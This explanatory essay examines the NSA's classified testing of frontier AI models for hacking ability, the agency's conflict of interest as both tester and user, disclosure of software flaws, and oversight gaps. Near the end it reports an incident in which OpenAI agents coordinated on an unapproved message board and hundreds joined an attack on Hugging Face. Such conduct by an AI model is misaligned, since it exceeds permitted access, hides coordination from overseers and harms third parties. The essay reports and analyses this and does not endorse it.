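
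The joint statement doesn't mention the reported request to pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This may be a polite objection to the request, although the companies could equally have been answering public critics. VandeHei says that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. The companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew about the weaknesses before it told everyone else.

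### What have named officials said about testing?

Named officials have said much less about the NSA's tests than about its wish for access to models. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, interpreted deputy director Tim Kosiba's August remarks about access to "all the models" as partly about procurement. It noted that Kosiba didn't name the models the NSA already relied on.

Even with access to every leading model, the NSA might test only a few for dangerous abilities and use the rest for its ordinary work. Kosiba's remarks are therefore good evidence of the agency's ambitions but weak evidence of what it has tested.

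Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, issued his own statement alongside the companies' on 5 December. He said developers had promised in a "White House Accord" to act responsibly, and called their cooperation with the government essential to national security. His statement supports the idea that the administration relies on the companies' cooperation, but it gives no details of any test.

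### Unnamed officials on tests of Mythos

Anonymous sources have been more specific. In May, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA had been testing Mythos, citing several people familiar with the matter. In August, current and former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that tests were under way to gauge the model's potential to hack into "highly protected foreign networks", and that the NSA could still use Anthropic's products despite an earlier government ban on the company.

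A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Disarmament means giving up a weapon, so the official evidently saw the model as something the United States could use against others, and the tests were probably meant at least partly to show what the NSA could do with it. The results could also help the agency estimate what a foreign intelligence service could do with the same model.

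The NSA has very likely tested Mythos's hacking ability, since the two reports agree and each relied on more than one person, though some of those people may be the same. Both reports are about the NSA as a whole, so they don't show whether AISC ran the tests.

### Has the administration rejected models?

On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them down. The article also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name the models, say when this happened, or describe the source. It attributes these actions to the administration rather than the NSA, and "the administration" could mean the White House or the Commerce Department.

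Some of these models may already be public knowledge. The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department's June export controls led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after Fable 5's launch. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Three models could count as "several", but no public evidence shows that an NSA test caused either restriction. "Rejected" also doesn't describe these cases very well, and VandeHei says the administration has kept this heavier regulation secret, so the article probably refers to at least one other model.

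A rejection is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, since EO 14409 rules out compulsory approval before release. It could still have happened, for example, if the government decided not to use a model on its classified networks, as any customer may, or if testers showed a developer an alarming result and the developer agreed to their request to delay the release.

The reported pause in encryption research seems to have worked in this second way. The administration made a request, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company complied, which suggests they had some choice. But the June export controls had already made refusal look risky, and the government is a large customer. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies proposing ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. If companies feel they can't say no,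 VandeHei's comparison with "a secret regulatory regime" is fair, even though nothing in the order forces them to obey.

There is some reason to trust the report. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco, and the companies' joint statement supports the article's main point about encryption. But the claim that the NSA is the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the best models is too strong, because CAISI has also evaluated unreleased models. The claim about rejected models is plausible, but it needs a named model or a second source before anyone relies on it.

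### How much does the testing cost?

The Washington Sun reported in September 2026 that the NSA was spending billions of dollars that year on testing AI models. The figure is for the NSA, not AISC, and is hard to check because the agency's budget is secret.

The test runs alone would cost far less than billions of dollars. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy, the British AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, cost $168 in computing. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about six million runs. The NSA would have higher costs because it needs cleared staff, secure buildings and its own copies of sensitive networks. Even so, Cyber Command asked for only $138 million for its whole "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2027.

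The figure is more believable if it includes the computers. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a chip shortage had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest models on classified networks. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks. According to The Next Web, the White House approved a secret emergency request for $9 billion to get the spy agencies more advanced chips. The money would pay for specialised federal data centres.

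Money that is requested may not be spent, and the chips would also run models for ordinary intelligence work, such as translating messages. If the NSA used a $1 billion data centre for testing one day a week, testing might account for about $140 million of the cost, but a journalist might reasonably describe the whole building as a place to test AI.

"Testing" is also ambiguous. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that defence and intelligence agencies had already spent billions on AI, partly to develop weapons and to test whether hostile AI could crack military networks and nuclear codes. Those tests check whether the network is secure and use the model only as a tool. The Washington Sun's figure may include similar work, in which case it can't be compared directly with the cost of a civilian evaluation programme. The chip shortage also suggests that, at least until the spring, the NSA had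 less capacity to test new models than a budget of billions might imply.

### What remains unpublished?

The NSA has not published the basic facts outsiders would need to judge its tests. The table shows the closest available information from other sources.

| What the NSA hasn't published | Why it matters | Closest public information |
|---|---|---|
| Results for any model | They would show what the tests found | Scores from CAISI and the British institute |
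| Methods, including the number of attempts and computing limits | The same model can pass or fail depending on these | The British institute's descriptions of its cyber ranges |
| Number of models tested | It would show whether the NSA tests most leading models or only a few | CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, on all subjects |
| Error rates | They would show how often the tests miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one | Repeated attempts in British tests, which give a rough idea of the role of chance |
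| Models designated as covered, delayed or rejected | They would show what effect the tests have | The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models |

Protect Democracy's lawsuit might uncover some records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the group criticised federal agencies for revealing so little about how they test models. But freedom of information law exempts properly classified material, so the suit is more likely to produce the unclassified framework than test scores.

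The error rates may be the hardest of the missing facts to obtain, because the NSA might not know them either. To see why they matter, suppose the agency tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and its test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. The test would catch nine of the dangerous models and miss one. It would also flag nine of the 90 harmless ones, so half of the 18 flagged models would be harmless.

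To measure its test's error rates, the NSA would need another way to find out which models were dangerous. It could watch what hackers do with a model after release, but not if the government had kept that model off the market. The agency could also have a second team test some of the models without seeing the first team's results. If the teams often disagreed, at least one would be making mistakes, but even if they agreed, both might have missed the same ability.

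## Who can check the NSA's judgement, when it also uses the models?

The congressional intelligence committees, the NSA's inspector general and sometimes federal judges can see classified material about the agency's tests. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them has repeated a test or checked a result. A check would be useful because the NSA both tests AI models and wants them for its own hacking, and its director decides which ones are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models.

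### What the NSA wants the models for

A task force that became public in May 2026 was meant to speed up the use of commercial AI models on the Pentagon's and the NSA's most secret networks. General Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced it in an internal email, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three unnamed people. A Cyber Command officer would lead the task force, and AISC would supply most of the technical expertise.

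This is one of the few reports about the NSA's use of commercial models that names the Center. AISC helped work out how to run the models safely on secret networks, which fits its published mission of promoting secure adoption. The report doesn't show AISC helping to hack anyone. But NSM-25 was still in force in May, so AISC was supposed to measure how dangerous these models were while also helping to install them, under an officer from the command that carries out offensive cyber operations.

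In early June the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA had begun to explore using Anthropic's Mythos in offensive operations. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). Curry's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) adds that they were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications. The agency had first used Mythos on its own systems and then started looking for flaws in Microsoft's. Both articles depend on the Financial Times report, so they count as one source, and neither establishes whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation.

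By August the New York Times was reporting that the NSA used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One. That month the deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and was "going to take advantage of that". President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, encourages this by directing defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

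### How the two roles could conflict

The NSA's interest as a user could bias the director's judgement in either direction. Designating a model as covered can give the government up to 30 days with it before any other partner, if the developer agrees. An agency that wants new models early therefore has a reason to set the threshold low. But an alarming test result can lead to restrictions, and the Commerce Department's export controls in June cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. To avoid losing access again, testers might describe the next model's abilities more mildly.

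The conflict could also affect what the agency asks a developer to do. Suppose the NSA finds that a model is very good at breaking into software that both hospitals and foreign ministries use. The developer could try to remove that ability, or keep it and limit who can use the model. An agency that breaks into foreign ministries would presumably prefer the second option. That may well be the right choice, since hospitals need the same ability to find and fix their own flaws. But an outsider couldn't tell whether the NSA had recommended it for that reason.

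The government and the developer also choose together which organisations get a covered model early. If a software company is one of them, it can start fixing flaws in its products at once, which protects its customers and makes them harder to spy on. The NSA would therefore have a reason to leave that company off the list, or at least not to hurry to add it.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has skewed a result or a recommendation in any of these ways. The limits on government use that EO 14409 calls for, and the access logs reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), could stop testers from giving an unreleased model to the agency's hackers. They would do less to stop testers from telling the hackers what the model can do.

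### What happens to the flaws that a test finds?

A model that is good at hacking may find unknown flaws in real software during a test. The NSA can tell the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw for everybody, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. The choice is hard because American agencies and many of their foreign targets run the same software, such as Microsoft's products. A flaw that lets the NSA into a target's network also leaves American networks open to anyone else who finds it.

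The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are agencies' interests in a flaw. The White House published the rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation.

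If they disagree, a board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as the Treasury and the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They weigh how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to more senior officials. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year.

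The NSA can't formally decide on its own to keep a flaw secret, but it runs the secretariat and will often know more than anyone else on the board about what a flaw is worth. The rules also allow exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners, and outsiders can't see how often agencies use them. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, but didn't say how many it kept secret.

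Secret flaws can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows and is widely believed to have come from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A few weeks later criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

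AI models strain this process in two ways, the first of which is the number of flaws they find. Mythos alone had found more than 10,000 unknown flaws by the summer, far more than a board that discusses them one at a time could handle. Most came from companies' own scans, which the rules don't cover, but even a few hundred from an NSA test would be a problem.

Models also make it riskier to keep a flaw secret. The board has to guess whether anyone else will find the flaw, and if a commercial model already has, someone else probably will too. That should push the board towards disclosure. But AISC could plausibly use secret flaws as test questions. Disclosing them would then spoil the questions, which would give the agency another reason to keep the flaws secret.

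It is also unclear whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models themselves. A jailbreak, for example, gets around a model's safeguards without necessarily exploiting faulty code. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would have the NSA's director review how well the process handles AI. That seems like an odd choice when the NSA has so much at stake in the process, unless other agencies also take part. A separate bill from Senator Warner, the Secure AI Development Act, would modernise the process and create a compulsory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

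### Does the NSA's expertise justify the arrangement?

One argument for letting the NSA both test and use the models is that its hacking experience makes its tests better. Suppose a model writes an exploit that works on a practice server three times out of four and crashes it the fourth. A civilian tester might record a 75% success rate, while someone who has broken into guarded networks would know that one crash can alert the defenders and end the operation. The same person might also notice a dull trick that works nearly everywhere but a civilian would ignore. If the NSA kept its testers away from its hackers, the testers' knowledge would go out of date as methods changed.

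I find this convincing as an argument about who should design the tests, but it depends on trusting the agency to use its knowledge honestly.

 The NSA's history with encryption standards gives some evidence both for and against that trust.

In the 1970s the NSA got changes made to DES, a proposed government encryption standard, without explaining them. Outside researchers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 they worked out that the changes had protected DES against a powerful attack that nobody outside government and IBM had known about. However, the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which was easier to guess. In 2006 NIST approved Dual EC DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had put a secret weakness in a standard. Experts took this to be Dual EC DRBG, and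 NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

The NSA used its expertise to strengthen one standard and apparently to weaken the other. Outsiders could study both because NIST had published the algorithms, but nobody outside the government can study the classified benchmark that way.

### Could research centres check the results?

The director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody with the right technical expertise to catch mistakes. That is slightly too strong, because the director has to consult the head of CISA and other officials. But CISA may struggle to challenge the NSA on a technical point. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters" after it lost nearly all its senior career officials.

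In October the Federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint some of the federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profit companies run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor would examine the model, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, divides the work in a similar way.

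The Federation admits that an extra step takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. That is probably true for one model. In the earlier example of Heron, the invented model with a 30-day review, an assessor who needed ten days could work alongside the NSA without delaying the review. But if several developers submitted models in the same month, the centres would need enough people and AI chips to test them all at once. FedRAMP is not an encouraging precedent, because its approvals have often taken many months.

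Security clearances are less of a problem because the centres already do classified work. The government could show them the benchmark instead of sharing it with a university department or a private testing company. The centres would still need people who understand both AI models and classified work, and AI companies compete for the same people.

The proposal is weakest on independence. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess, but they do rely on the government. The Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, sponsors all the centres on the Federation's list and would choose the assessors. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, and they would help with speed.

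A centre in that position could still catch honest mistakes, such as a badly configured model that scores too low. It would have much more trouble telling its main customer that the customer's wish for early access had led to too low a threshold. The Energy Department's national laboratories might do better. Many are also federally funded research centres with cleared staff, but they answer to a different department. It would also help if any disagreement between the assessor and the NSA's director went to the congressional intelligence committees in writing.

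### How much has to be secret?

Secrecy is much easier to justify for the classified benchmark than for the voluntary framework, because the benchmark may contain software flaws and network details that the government has to hide anyway. Even the threshold might be worth hiding, because a company could otherwise tune a model to score just below it.

Secrecy is still a problem for developers, who can decline to lend a model but “can’t decline the label”, as Koopman put it in the post quoted by Breaking Defense. The government could reduce this problem by letting a few cleared employees at each company see their own model's results.

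Judging by the order and press reports, the framework is mostly about procedure, so a foreign spy would learn little about hacking from it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

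Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* goes further and argues that the order should have created a public evaluation standard. A public standard would let any company check its own model in advance. It couldn't replace the classified tests, for the reasons above, but the government could have both.

### The senators' questions

Warner and four other Democratic senators asked for many of the missing facts in a letter dated 3 August (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They asked which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk, and what part the NSA plays. They also asked whether independent experts could join the benchmarking, and under what legal authority. Their other questions covered how a company could respond to a decision against it, including whether it would get notice, a chance to present technical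 evidence, and an appeal.

The senators gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They addressed the letter to the departments of State, Treasury and Commerce and to three White House officials, but not to the NSA or the Defense Department. So even a full reply might have come from people who knew more about the rules than about the tests.

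No reply seems to have become public, though the senators may have received one privately. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were still seeking answers on 6 October, this time about the industry's influence on the unreleased framework.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The NSA is not a defendant. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even a complete victory would not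 make the NSA's tests public.

The science office released 132 pages within about two weeks. The AI researcher Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that grey redaction boxes covered nearly all the interesting material. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

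The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the government's letter of 30 October. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full.

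The index is more informative than the 132 pages. It lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 records, nearly all emails, of AI labs being told which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. These records are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest probably concern the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but the latest is dated almost seven weeks after the framework.

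This is the best public evidence so far that companies have used the trusted-partner system. It doesn't prove that the NSA's director had designated a model, because the Commerce Department was already writing about "Covered Models" in June, before the classified threshold was due.

The government has stronger reasons for keeping the emails secret than for keeping the framework secret. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Publishing the names would also show anyone trying to steal a powerful hacking tool which organisations have early access to it.

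The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. But the White House official who defended keeping the document private in August had implied that it was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or only part of the document may be classified. Officials might also have classified it later, which the rules have long allowed in some circumstances, even after someone has requested a document. The government also cites an exemption for internal advice and deliberation, which seems a poor fit for a finished document whose contents officials had gone through with companies.

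Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November, and none seems to have become public since. A judge could read the seven pages in private before deciding, though judges usually give a lot of weight to what the government says about national security.

### Who can see inside?

Several bodies can examine part of the NSA's work with AI models. The table lists their usual powers, because no public document describes how any of them oversees the classified benchmark.

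| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified briefings, reports and budgets | Question officials, demand documents, change the law or the budget | They rely heavily on what the agency tells them |
| The NSA's inspector general | The agency's records and staff | Audit programmes and investigate complaints | The defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, but must tell Congress |
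| Federal courts | Evidence in a particular case, sometimes including secrets | Order the release of records or block an unlawful decision | Somebody with the right to sue has to bring a case |
| Developers | Their own model and tests, and perhaps their classified results | Publish their findings, add safeguards or refuse to take part | They can't normally see the classified tasks |

The committees are probably best placed to check the NSA's judgement. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", and Warner seems to have learned about the Mythos test from Rudd. But the dispute over Warner's account of that test shows that a briefing can settle little. A committee would learn more from the test records, if it had a cleared expert to read them.

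An inspector general could check whether the agency followed its own rules, for example by comparing the access logs for an unreleased model with a list of the NSA's hacking staff. Judging whether the threshold is in the right place would be harder. The office's independence also depends partly on the President, who dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

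Kosiba has said that humans at the NSA will "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. Under that promise, the agency would check its own compliance with surveillance law and internal rules, which has little to do with whether a test result is right.

A court has already limited one government decision about an AI company. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on military uses of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One. That label clearly harmed Anthropic, but calling a model "covered" has no direct legal effect under EO 14409, so a developer might find it hard to show a judge that being labeled this way had done any harm.

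Developers know their models best, and they can compare the government's conclusion with their own tests. They have a commercial reason to play down danger, although OpenAI put both its Astra models in its highest risk category. Companies can also set terms for the NSA as a customer. In May, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a planned classified contract with Anthropic would keep its model from being used on Americans' data. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts. That term would protect privacy, but it wouldn't limit hacking abroad or make the tests more accurate. Anthropic would also need some way to find out if the NSA broke the term.

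### What an evaluator that publishes can offer

The investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a more open check. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. They published their own analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, as Protect Democracy's complaint recounts. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

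A reader can compare the two reports, question the numbers and see which safeguards failed. Another company can use the reports to fix its own test environment. If the NSA found the same behaviour in a classified test, it could warn the developer, but other companies might never hear about it.

METR and Redwood were limited too, because they worked at OpenAI's invitation and presumably depended on the company for the transcripts. They were explaining an accident that was already public, which is easier to write about than an unpatched flaw in a military network. The NSA couldn't publish everything in the same way, but it could publish how many models it had tested, how many attempts each model got and how often a second team reached the same result, without revealing any test questions.

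CAISI reportedly paused its publications in June, which suggests that putting a civilian agency in charge wouldn't guarantee openness. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, says CAISI's staff have since begun reporting informally to a White House office, and that this has raised concerns about the center's independence. METR and Redwood don't answer to the White House, but they have no right to see a classified test.
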